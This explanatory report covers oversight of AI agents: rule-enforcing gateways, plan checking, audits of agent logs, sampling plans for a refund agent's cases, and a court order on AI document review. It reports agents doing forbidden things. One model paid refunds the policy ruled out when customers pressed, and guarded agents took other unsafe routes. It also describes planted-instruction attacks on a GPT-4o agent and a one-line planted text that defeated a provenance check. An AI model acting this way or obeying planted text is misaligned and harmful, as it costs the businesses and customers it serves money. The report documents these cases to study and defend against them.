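Kamath and colleagues also proved that if a run has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after any request that Agent-C allows. The design should therefore produce full compliance, so the number of solved tasks is more informative. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never broke a rule in the shop, but it still failed about a fifth of the tasks there. It failed many more at the airline desk, though faulty answer keys probably account for some of those failures.

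The researchers also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. In one, Mia Garcia paid by credit card but insists on a refund to her PayPal account and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, although its instructions ruled this out. The model carried out the forbidden request in 29 percent of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

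The checks slow the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. DynaGuard, a rival system in which a second language model judges each request, took 494 seconds and did much worse. Agents using it solved only 9.6 percent of the shop tasks, fewer than agents with no guard, possibly because it blocked many legitimate requests.

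Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always help an agent finish its work. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on the same kind of customer service tasks, in which a guard stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax", but note that the finding comes from a single study. Before relying on a guard, the refund company should measure how many cases the agent still finishes correctly, as well as how many requests the guard blocks.

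### Checking a whole plan before it starts

If an agent writes out its plan first, software can check the plan before the agent acts on any customer's account. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds this check to CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. A second model reads emails and other untrusted material but can't use any tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't change the plan.

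CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, then gives the diagram to a model checker, which tests whether every path obeys the rules. Suppose the plan is to verify the customer's identity if the order is over $100, and then issue the refund. The rule is

**A**[¬refund **U** verified],

which means that on all paths (**A**), no refund happens until (**U**) the agent has verified the customer. The path for small orders breaks the rule because it skips the verification. The model checker reports this path, CaMeLoT describes the problem in plain English, and the first model rewrites the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the model runs out of attempts.

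The method can also test whether something will eventually happen, for example whether the agent will close every case it opens. An engine that only permits or blocks requests can't guarantee that an action will happen, because it can stop an agent from paying a refund too early but can't make the agent pay one that the company owes.

CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it doesn't track how many times a loop will run and treats any number of repetitions as possible. For example, if a plan verifies each person on a list and then pays them, CaMeLoT might reject it because the loop could run zero times, even if the list always contains two people. It also leaves rules about specific values, such as a $500 limit, to CaMeL's checks during the run. The method probably suits invoice processing better than customer service, where the next step often depends on what the customer writes.

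### False alarms and incomplete logs

Enforcing rules during a run requires the same information as reviewing the log afterwards, and logs often lack it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to thousands of recorded runs from public security tests. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

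In one large collection of agent runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material that a GPT-4o agent read. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of the runs with no attack (36 of 123). At that rate, the refund company would get about 2,900 false alarms from 10,000 legitimate cases. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs.

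The main cause was missing information. These logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same results. None of the logs recorded when the actions took place, so the researchers couldn't test a rule such as "approval within the past 30 minutes" on them. They also found a mistake in their software, which searched for approvals by looking for "ack", as in "acknowledge", and so mistook some unrelated Slack tools for approvals. After they corrected this and a similar error, the detection rate rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

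The rules raised an alarm before the final harmful action in 52.4 percent of the successful attacks, and only at that action in another 17.7 percent. An engine could still block the action at that point, but an employee reading the log the next morning would be too late. The study used only old recordings, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done if the software had stopped them.

More specific rules, such as checking where the payee's account number came from, were better at separating attacks from normal work. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check by planting one line of text, which worked in 94 to 99 percent of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers prevented this by tying each account number to the lookup that produced it. The refund company would therefore need to log who approved each refund, when, for which order, and where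 the account number came from.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proofs establish that every action the software permits obeys the written rules, judged by the recorded facts. This protects the company's money only if the rules express what the company wants, the recorded facts are true, and every payment goes through the software.

Even experts write rules that don't express what they want. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues translated the gift card option into a check that the payment method's ID contains "gift_card". On its own, that check would also permit a refund to somebody else's gift card.

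AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contains a more serious error. In its example, a bank's agent should lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact with an advisor. The printed rule does the opposite, permitting trading unless there has been contact in the past 15 minutes. Another rule in the example is meant to cap the value of trades in a session, but it adds up the costs in requests for market prices instead. The refund company can find such errors by testing its rules on a few cases where it knows which requests should pass. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records decisions without blocking anything, but the company must remember to switch enforcement on afterwards.

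A correct rule also fails if it relies on false information. In AWS's rule against refunds after 90 days, the current date comes from the system's clock, but the order date comes from the agent's request. If the agent enters last week's date for an order from last year, the engine will permit the refund. The rule would be safer if it took the order date from the order database, much as Agent-C looks up who owns an order. Agent-C's guarantee holds only if no other program changes the data in the meantime.

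The engine also can't block refunds that bypass the gateway. If the agent has a password for the payment system, it can issue a refund directly, so the company should set the payment system to accept refund requests only from the gateway. AWS also notes that rules about history don't control requests between a gateway and agents running in a different AWS account or region.

Even when all these conditions hold, a refund can go to the wrong customer. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's account, then enters a different account number in the payment request. A rule can prevent this by requiring the number to match one from an earlier lookup. But if two customers are named Davis and the agent looks up the wrong one, the numbers will match. The money will then go to someone who returned nothing, even though the refund is under $500, the account is real and the agent followed every step in the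 right order.

The limit caps the damage. If the agent pays at most one refund per case and gets 100 of the 10,000 cases wrong, the company loses less than $50,000. But the engine logs all 10,000 refunds as permitted, so the company can find the wrong ones only by examining the cases.

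## Auditing a batch by sample: what a few hundred checks can prove

Checking all 10,000 of the refund company's monthly cases would take about 833 hours, while checking 299 would take about 25. If the company picks those 299 at random, the results can support a precise claim about the whole month. In acceptance sampling, the company accepts or rejects a whole batch of work based on a random sample from it.

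### From telephone parts to office work

The method comes from the Bell telephone system, where it was impractical to test every part a factory delivered. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes a sampling plan with two numbers, a sample size and an acceptance number. The inspector tests a random sample from the batch. If the sample contains no more defects than the acceptance number, the batch passes. Otherwise, the inspector tests every remaining part.

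A sampling plan can accept a bad batch or reject a good one. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch whose error rate is exactly the most the buyer will tolerate. Worse batches are less likely to pass. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch of the producer's normal quality. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, batches of 1,000 parts normally contain 1 percent defects, and the buyer wants at most a 10 percent chance of accepting a batch with 5 percent defects. The plan that requires the least inspection on average is to test 130 parts and allow up to three defects.

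*The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) reports that the Second World War greatly boosted the method because the military had to be sure of the quality of its supplies. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, reached its third edition in January 2026. ISO recommends it for maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts, so applying it to refund cases is not unusual.

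### A clean sample of 299 cases

Suppose the refund company wants at most a 5 percent risk of accepting a month's batch in which 1 percent or more of the 10,000 cases, meaning at least 100, are wrong. At the end of July, a program numbers the cases and draws 299 at random. An accountant works out the right result for each from the order record, the return slip and the bank statement, then compares it with what the agent did. The company accepts the batch if all 299 are right; otherwise, staff check the other 9,701.

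In a batch with 1 percent errors, each draw has a 99 percent chance of picking a correct case. The chance of 299 correct cases is

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495,

just under 5 percent. For any other error rate *p*, the company needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05, which is roughly 3/*p*. To exclude an error rate of 0.1 percent, it would need 2,995 correct cases, or about 250 hours of checking. These figures are slightly cautious. Because the program never draws the same case twice, 294 and 2,588 cases would be enough in a batch of 10,000.

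A clean sample excludes an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a batch that bad would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of accepted batches are good. If every monthly batch were that bad, about one in twenty would still pass, and every accepted batch would be bad. Dodge and Romig recognized that buyers would prefer a promise about the batches they receive, but didn't offer one because it would depend on how often the producer submits bad batches.

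The July batch could still contain 99 errors, and the sample doesn't show where they are. But the company can put a tighter limit on its long-run average error rate if it always checks the whole batch after a failed sample. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) calculated the highest average error rate that can remain after inspection, however good or bad the incoming work is. For the 299-case plan, it is about 12 errors per 10,000 cases. The average is highest when the agent gets about 33 cases wrong each month, because 37 percent of its batches then pass with nearly all their errors. If the agent makes more errors than that, more of its batches fail and staff correct them.

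### Allowing a few errors

The 299-case plan often rejects good batches. If the agent gets only 0.2 percent of cases wrong, or 20 in the month, the sample will contain at least one error 45 percent of the time. The company can reduce these false rejections by drawing a larger sample and allowing a few errors in it. Each plan below has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a batch with 1 percent errors. The last two columns assume the agent's error rate is 0.2 percent.

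| Errors allowed | Cases in the sample | Chance of rejecting the batch | Average number of cases checked per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% | 4,670 |
| 1 | 473 | 24% | 2,800 |
| 3 | 773 | 7% | 1,430 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 2% | 1,230 |

The plan with the smallest sample takes the most work, because staff have to check the whole batch almost every other month. At five minutes per case, it would take 389 hours a month on average, while the plan that allows five errors would take 103. Dodge and Romig found the same pattern in batches of 1,000 parts. A plan that sampled 75 parts and allowed no defects required 340 inspections on average, while one that sampled 170 and allowed two defects required 205.

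The best plan depends on the agent's usual error rate, which the company has to estimate from earlier months. The company also has to choose the plan before it sees any results.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If the company's reviewer notices only 40 percent of errors, the reviewer will report an error in only 0.4 percent of cases from a batch with 1 percent errors. To exclude a 1 percent error rate, the company needs 0.996^*n* to be at most 0.05, which takes 748 cases with no reported error instead of 299. If it kept the 299-case plan, a batch with 1 percent errors would pass 30 percent of the time.

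The company can estimate the reviewer's detection rate by slipping cases with known errors into the sample. A larger sample makes up for missed errors only if the reviewer misses them by chance. A reviewer who doesn't know that a restocking fee applies to opened electronics will approve every case in which the agent omitted it, however large the sample is.

False alarms matter too, especially when the plan allows no errors. If the reviewer wrongly flags one in 200 correct cases, a flawless batch will fail the 299-case plan 78 percent of the time. A second person should therefore confirm each reported error before the company rejects the batch.

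### One wrong payment of 50,000 dollars

All these plans count errors, so they treat a 20-dollar mistake the same as a 50,000-dollar one. Suppose 9,900 of the month's cases average 50 dollars, the other 100 are supplier invoices for 50,000 dollars each, and the agent has paid one of those invoices to the wrong account. The error rate is 0.01 percent, and a random sample of 299 cases will miss the payment 97 percent of the time. The company would have to check 9,500 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

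It makes more sense to check all 100 large invoices. That takes about eight hours and covers 91 percent of the money. The company can then draw a random sample from the small invoices.

If there is no clear line between large and small payments, the company can draw cases in proportion to their value, so that a 500-dollar refund is ten times as likely to be drawn as a 50-dollar one. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to estimate what share of all the money is misstated. The reviewer records the misstated share of each sampled payment, such as 25 percent for a refund that the books show as 200 dollars but should have been 150. The auditor keeps drawing payments until the estimate is precise enough.

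In simulations, drawing by value required fewer checks than drawing every payment with equal probability, especially when a few payments held most of the money. Shekhar and colleagues assume, however, that an error can't cost more than the recorded amount. A 20-dollar refund can cost more than 20 dollars if its confirmation email reveals another customer's bank details. The company should therefore give more weight to cases that could do more damage, even if the amount is small. If it can't tolerate a single error of some kind, it has to prevent that error or check every case in which it could occur.

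### Using a model's scores without trusting them

The company may also want to check more of the cases where the agent reported low confidence. This finds more errors per hour, but it distorts the estimated error rate for the batch. Suppose the agent reported low confidence in 2,000 cases, of which 10 percent are wrong, and high confidence in 8,000, of which 1 percent are wrong. The true error rate is 2.8 percent. If reviewers check 200 low-confidence cases and 100 high-confidence ones, they will find about 21 errors in 300 cases, or 7 percent.

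The solution is to calculate the error rate separately for each group and weight it by the group's size:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends using confidence to divide cases into groups, without treating it as a probability of being correct.

A company can also have a second model judge all 10,000 cases and use a human-checked sample to correct the result. Suppose the model finds errors in 2 percent of the batch. In a random sample of 500 cases, it flags 10 errors and a careful human reviewer finds 15. The model's rate was one percentage point too low in the sample, so the company raises its estimate for the whole batch to 3 percent. The sample has to come from the batch being audited because the judging model's error rates may not carry over from one agent to another. For example, the model may be worse at assessing long runs, and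 some agents produce more of those.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared the two approaches in a partly simulated test with four agents. With reused error rates, the average error in the estimated success rate reached 24.5 percentage points for one agent, and the method never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With a fresh random sample for each agent, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

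### Looking early and stopping when the result pleases

A reviewer may want to stop early after finding no errors in the first 150 cases, or to continue after finding an error in the last case. Either decision changes the risks, because the calculations above assume that the company fixed the sample size in advance.

Suppose the reviewer finds one error among the 299 cases. The manager extends the sample to 473 cases, the right size for a plan that allows one error, instead of rejecting the batch. Each plan on its own has a 5 percent risk of accepting a batch with 1 percent errors, but giving the batch two chances to pass raises the risk to 7.6 percent. If the manager discards each failed sample and draws a new one, a batch with that error rate has about a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts.

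Looking at the results after every case does more harm. A standard 95 percent confidence interval is a range that contains the true rate in 95 percent of samples if the analyst calculates it only once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5 percent of the audits. In the others, someone who stopped at the wrong moment would have reported an interval that missed the true rate.

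Dodge and Romig allowed one extra look by setting in advance the size of a second sample and the number of errors allowed. Wald's (1945) *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* describes a test that can stop after any case. The company names a good error rate, say 0.2 percent, and a bad one, say 1 percent. It then divides the probability of the results so far at the bad rate by their probability at the good rate. This ratio starts at 1. A correct case multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, and an error multiplies it by 0.01/0.002, or 5.

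For a 5 percent risk of a wrong decision in each direction, the company rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. It can accept the batch after 366 correct cases with no errors, and each error adds about 200 correct cases to that requirement. By Wald's approximate formula, a batch with 0.2 percent errors needs about 550 checks on average, compared with 773 in the fixed plan that allows three errors. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer checks on average at either of the two chosen rates. A single audit can still run much longer than average, as Armitage notes in *Sequential Analysis*, a history of these methods.

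### Hunting for a weak group of cases

Wald's test still draws cases at random from the whole batch, but a reviewer who finds two errors in gift-card refunds will want to check more gift-card refunds. This is a sensible way to find problems. However, it doesn't give a valid estimate of the average error rate, because the reviewer has deliberately looked for bad cases.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to make such a search statistically valid by changing the question to whether the system does badly on any sizable group of cases. The user chooses the smallest group size that matters, such as 5 percent of all cases, and the lowest acceptable accuracy. The method then tests two opposing hypotheses.

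| Hypothesis | What it asserts | What follows if the evidence rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | Every group of at least that size meets the minimum accuracy | The system has a weak group |
| The auditor's | By a set number of checks, the auditor will have settled on groups below the minimum | The system has passed this audit |

To measure the evidence against the model's hypothesis, the auditor makes a series of imaginary bets. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets, before each check, that the chosen group is weak. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 83 percent and the auditor bets that the group's accuracy is only 63 percent. A wrong result multiplies the money by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and a correct result multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If the group's true accuracy is exactly 83 percent, the average multiplier is

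0.17 × (0.37/0.17) + 0.83 × (0.63/0.83) = 0.37 + 0.63 = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to gain anything. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor will lose money on average.

Statisticians call the running total an e-process. When every group meets the minimum, the expected total is at most one dollar, however the auditor chooses groups or decides when to stop. Ville's inequality then implies that the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The auditor can therefore look at the total after every check and declare that there is a weak group as soon as it reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

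With these bets, six wrong results in ten checks would bring the total to about 35 dollars, enough for the auditor to stop. Five would bring it to about 12 dollars. If the group's true accuracy were 58 percent, the auditor would typically need about 18 checks.

Zhou and colleagues also developed versions that adjust the bet size as results come in, allow for a period of searching before the auditor finds the weak group, or do both. In their simulations, the version that does both was the most likely of the four to detect a weak group.

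The evidence for a pass works the same way, with bets that the results will be good, but the auditor can't start these bets until the set number of checks is complete. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test could usefully declare a pass earlier, because the auditor might still find the weak group in the remaining checks. If the auditor bets on 93 percent accuracy from that point, 27 correct results in a row are enough for a pass.

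Whether a system passes an audit depends as much on the auditor as on the system. In one simulation, the system answered science questions well in biology and physics but badly in chemistry. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the system. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 checks to find it. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any weak group, and the proof of this assumes an unlimited number of checks.

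### An audit of facts extracted from clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real system at an urban medical center. A language model read discharge summaries and social workers' notes and extracted facts about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing, used drugs or had relatives to contact. Human experts had already done the same for 81 notes, with 28 categories per note, which gave 2,268 answers to compare.

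The model agreed with the experts on 88 percent of the answers, but agreement varied greatly between categories. It was 100 percent for the date of a patient's last drug use, 68 percent for patients' contacts and 58 percent for whether a patient was a high priority. The researchers set the minimum at 83 percent, so a check of only the average would have passed the system even though 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

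Each simulated audit began with 20 random answers. A small set of neural networks then predicted where the system was likely to be wrong, and the auditor chose the next answer from the 5 percent with the lowest predicted accuracy. If no such group seemed to fall below the minimum, the auditor explored more widely. After each check, the networks were retrained on all the results. Their inputs were the text of the note and the definition of the category, with no indication of which categories were weak. Bets on a pass could begin at the 40th check, and the audit ended after at most 400 checks. The researchers repeated this 40 times.

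The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the auditor always sampled less accurate categories more often. The version with adjustable bets and a search period detected the problem most often and with the fewest checks, apart from an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

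A single category makes up only 3.6 percent of the answers, less than the 5 percent minimum for a group. The audit therefore shows that the system has a weak area spanning more than one category, but it doesn't show that any particular category fails. The 40 audits all drew on the same 81 notes, so they show how much the result depends on which answers the auditor happened to draw, but not how the system would do on new patients. Where the experts made a mistake, the audit counted a correct answer as wrong.

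### What has to be true of the sample

A sample supports a claim about the whole batch only if its cases are chosen at random. Checking the first 299 cases of the month, for example, would miss a problem that began on the 20th. The company should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the selection can't affect the work.

The chance of catching a problem also depends on whether the company samples suppliers or individual invoices. Suppose 1 percent of suppliers use an invoice layout that the agent always misreads. If the company picks 30 suppliers at random and checks ten invoices from each, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them uses that layout and the check misses the problem. If it instead draws 300 invoices individually from the whole batch, and all suppliers send equal numbers of invoices, the chance of missing the problem is only about 5 percent.

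Repeated runs of the same test case cause a similar problem because they tend to succeed or fail together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a certificate for automated grading that did not account for this. The grading error was supposed to exceed the certificate's limit at most 5 percent of the time, but it did so in 17.5 percent of trials when the researchers resampled whole tasks.

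The company also needs to define an error before anyone sees the sample, so that reviewers can't decide afterwards that an awkward mistake was too minor to count. If the agent refunds the right amount but sends the customer a confusing email, one reviewer may count an error and another may not. If the plan allows no errors, that one decision can determine whether the whole batch passes.

### When the evidence expires

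July's sample remains good evidence about July's 10,000 cases, but using it to predict August's error rate also assumes that the agent and the cases stay the same. The ISO standard applies to a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and it requires separate treatment for different processes. A new model, new instructions or a new payment tool can each be a new process.

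Suppose the provider replaces the model on July 16. A random sample of 299 cases still supports a claim about the whole month, but only about 150 of them come from the new model. If all 150 are correct, the company can rule out an error rate of about 2 percent or higher for the new model, but it can't rule out 1 percent. The company also can't assume that a model with a better average is better on every kind of case, since Milletarì and Kundu's bank support tests suggested otherwise.

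A method that lets auditors look at the results continuously still has this problem. Ameur and colleagues prove their guarantee for one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks. It doesn't cover updates to the agent or a mixture of agents, because the true rate would then change during the audit.

The error rate can also rise when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose it gets 0.3 percent of ordinary refunds wrong and 6 percent of gift-card refunds. When gift cards account for 5 percent of cases, the overall error rate is 0.6 percent. After the holidays, they account for 20 percent, and the overall rate rises to 1.4 percent, above the company's limit. The company couldn't detect this from the old certificate, but records of how many cases of each kind arrive would show the shift toward gift cards immediately.

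ISO's switching rules adjust sampling as quality changes. If the results get worse, the company moves to stricter sampling or stops relying on samples. If they stay good for long enough, it can draw smaller samples or skip some batches. When the provider announces a new model, the company should return to the full sample, because the reduction was based on the old model's results. It should also keep checking some random cases every week, since a provider may change a model without announcing it.

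## Schulte v. LinkedIn: sampling an AI document review in court

When the refund company audits its agent, its managers see the results. In a lawsuit, the opposing side most wants to know how many errors a document review contains, but it usually can't draw the sample itself.

In discovery, a stage of a US civil case, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. A large company may have to search millions of emails and files. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff et al., 2026) cites a case in which the work on 322,524 documents cost $791,700. The federal rules limit discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, and they require a lawyer to certify that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry, but not that it is perfect.

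### From reading everything to letting software choose

Lawyers long assumed that having people read every document was the most reliable method. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, tested this with data from a public evaluation of search methods. They reported that people working by hand found between 25 and 80 percent of the relevant documents, while people assisted by software (technology-assisted review) found between 67 and 86 percent. In 2012, in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, Judge Andrew Peck in New York wrote the first court opinion approving technology-assisted review. Two more opinions by Peck, the last in 2016, helped make its use routine and leave the choice to the side handing over the documents.

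The most common form of the older software, continuous active learning, scores documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people read the highest-scoring ones first. The software learns from their decisions and updates the scores. The team stops when few relevant documents still turn up, and leaves the rest unread. Generative tools don't need this training. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and a language model applies the description to each document.

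### LinkedIn's review

LinkedIn used a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR to review documents in an antitrust case in the Northern District of California. LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolizing professional social networking and overcharging them. Judge Laurel Beeler's 12-page order, filed on July 1, 2026, resolved a dispute about how LinkedIn was selecting documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes the order in detail.

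LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings, or combinations of keywords, over the files of 19 employees, which left 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR then classified each document by relevance, returning a recommendation, a written rationale and citations to the text. People checked samples from each category of the tool's decisions. Relativity aiR only sorts documents, so it isn't an agent in the full sense, but someone can audit its large batch of decisions in the same way as a month of refund cases.

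On May 15, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs the search strings and told them it would use aiR. When they asked for more, LinkedIn added that it had used no training documents, that aiR was making the final decisions on relevance, and that people were checking samples. The plaintiffs then asked the court to order LinkedIn to stop filtering documents with search strings, to run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees, and to disclose its error rate, the number of human reviewers, and its estimates of elusion (the share of documents discarded by the tool that were relevant).

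Beeler refused all three, for reasons quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). The plaintiffs objected to filtering in general but never showed that the 25 strings were too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant processing several terabytes. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs come back to court if the talks failed.

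Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the request for error rates. First, an earlier order in the case, which set the rules for electronic documents, required each side to disclose only whether it intended to use technology-assisted review to filter out irrelevant documents. LinkedIn had done that and had answered further questions. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. Courts rarely allow this unless the party asking can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs pointed only to the 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that this number alone was not enough.

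### What the order settled

| Question | What the court decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| May LinkedIn filter with search strings first? | Yes, since nobody had shown the strings to be deficient | Whether these 25 strings miss relevant documents |
| Must LinkedIn disclose error rates and elusion? | No, on this evidence | Whether a documented gap would change the answer |
| May an AI tool make the final decisions? | Nobody asked the court to forbid it | How a court would rule on an objection |
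| Did aiR select the right documents? | The court did not examine this | The tool's accuracy in this case |

Peck, who now works at the law firm DLA Piper, calls the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But Peck (2026) also notes in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned that use. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) stress in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that Beeler did not declare she was approving AI. Even Relativity does not claim that she did. Cristin Traylor, one of its directors, writes in *When the Court Doesn't Blink* that the question "was never really up for discussion".

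The court called aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review" in its order, and Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026) infer in *Old Rules, New Tools* that courts will treat generative tools as a new version of the older software. Their prediction rests on one order, which binds no other court. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in December 2025. It declined to forbid AI review that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case as complex as the one before it.

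### Recall, precision and elusion

Three measures describe how well a review separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones:

- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review selected.
- Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant.
- Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 documents and selects 10,000, of which 8,000 are relevant. Its precision is 80 percent. If elusion is 1 percent, the 90,000 discarded documents include 900 relevant ones, so recall is

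8,000 / (8,000 + 900) = 89.9%.

Because the discard pile is so large, a small change in elusion makes a large difference to recall.

| Elusion | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 90% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 82% |

If LinkedIn had disclosed only an elusion rate, the plaintiffs could not have told a good review from a bad one. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 documents are relevant and a tool selects 10,000 at random. It will find about 100 of the relevant documents and leave about 900 among the 90,000 it discards. Elusion is again 1 percent, but recall is only 10 percent.

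Sampling error can also make recall estimates imprecise. Lawyers often use samples of 385 documents, the standard size for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. In the first example, finding four relevant documents in a sample of 385 discarded ones would be consistent with elusion from 0.3 to 2.7 percent, and so with recall from 97 down to 77 percent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of 385, or even 2,400, may expose a major failure but "cannot guarantee success".

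### Errors outside the discard pile

With continuous active learning, a common way to estimate recall is to sample only the documents nobody read. This assumes that people correctly judged every document they read. If a reviewer marked a relevant email as irrelevant, the email is not among the unread documents, so the sample can't include it.

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest uses a hypothetical review of five million documents to show how large the effect can be. A second set of reviewers checks a sample from each of three groups.

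| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by a person | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion-only method counts all 250,000 selected documents as relevant and adds only the 80,000 in the unread pile to the total, which gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76 percent. With all three samples, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37 percent. Most of the missed relevant documents are in the pile that the elusion-only method leaves out. Weighting each group by its size is called stratified sampling.

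*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues, compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a lawsuit. In the five instances that Forrest lists, the elusion-only estimate of recall was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the stratified estimate. In one, the estimates were 91 and 55 percent. In another, they were 40 and 24 percent, so the review was poor by either measure. These instances were selected, so they don't show the average difference. The researchers blamed the difference on the assumption that first-pass decisions are correct, which they called "pure fiction".

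The reviewers in that Irish litigation were experienced barristers, but *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues) reports several odd patterns in how they worked. These patterns could have had a significant effect if nobody had noticed and controlled them. Forrest adds other causes, such as instructions that change during a review and staff who leave partway through.

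A study published in June 2026 by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap. Recall for a review with Relativity's older active-learning tool was estimated at 100 percent, because a sample of the unread documents contained nothing relevant. An expert then judged a random sample from the whole collection without knowing the review's decisions, and the estimate fell to 64 percent. Contract reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and the software had been trained on those decisions.

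These gaps may not apply to a tool like aiR, which classifies every document it receives. Its rejected documents are all in one pile, so a sample of that pile can catch any kind of wrongful rejection. The elusion-only method would still count every selected document as relevant, but this matters less. In the example with 8,000 relevant documents among 10,000 selected, it would estimate recall at 92 percent instead of 90. If only 5,000 of the selected documents were relevant, the estimate would still be 92 percent, while true recall would be 85.

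But a sample of aiR's decisions can't show what the search strings had already removed. If the strings let through 60 percent of the relevant documents and aiR finds 90 percent of those, the two stages together find 54 percent. Nobody outside LinkedIn knows the corresponding figures in this case. To estimate them, LinkedIn would have to sample the files that matched none of the 25 strings.

Many of the people who study these methods also sell them or use them for clients. Grossman and Cormack have a trademarked tool, and eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024) reports that the Irish project used a modified version of it. Their three co-authors worked at Grant Thornton Ireland. According to Forrest, the elusion-only method they criticized was Relativity's. Forrest's own employer provides e-discovery services, and Forrest has advised plaintiffs in several large cases. Three of the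 five people in Ahmadia's group work at Relativity. But for reviews that combine several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend validating the result with a single sample across the full collection, and the advice is easier to trust because rivals with opposite interests agree on it.

### Keeping the reviewers blind

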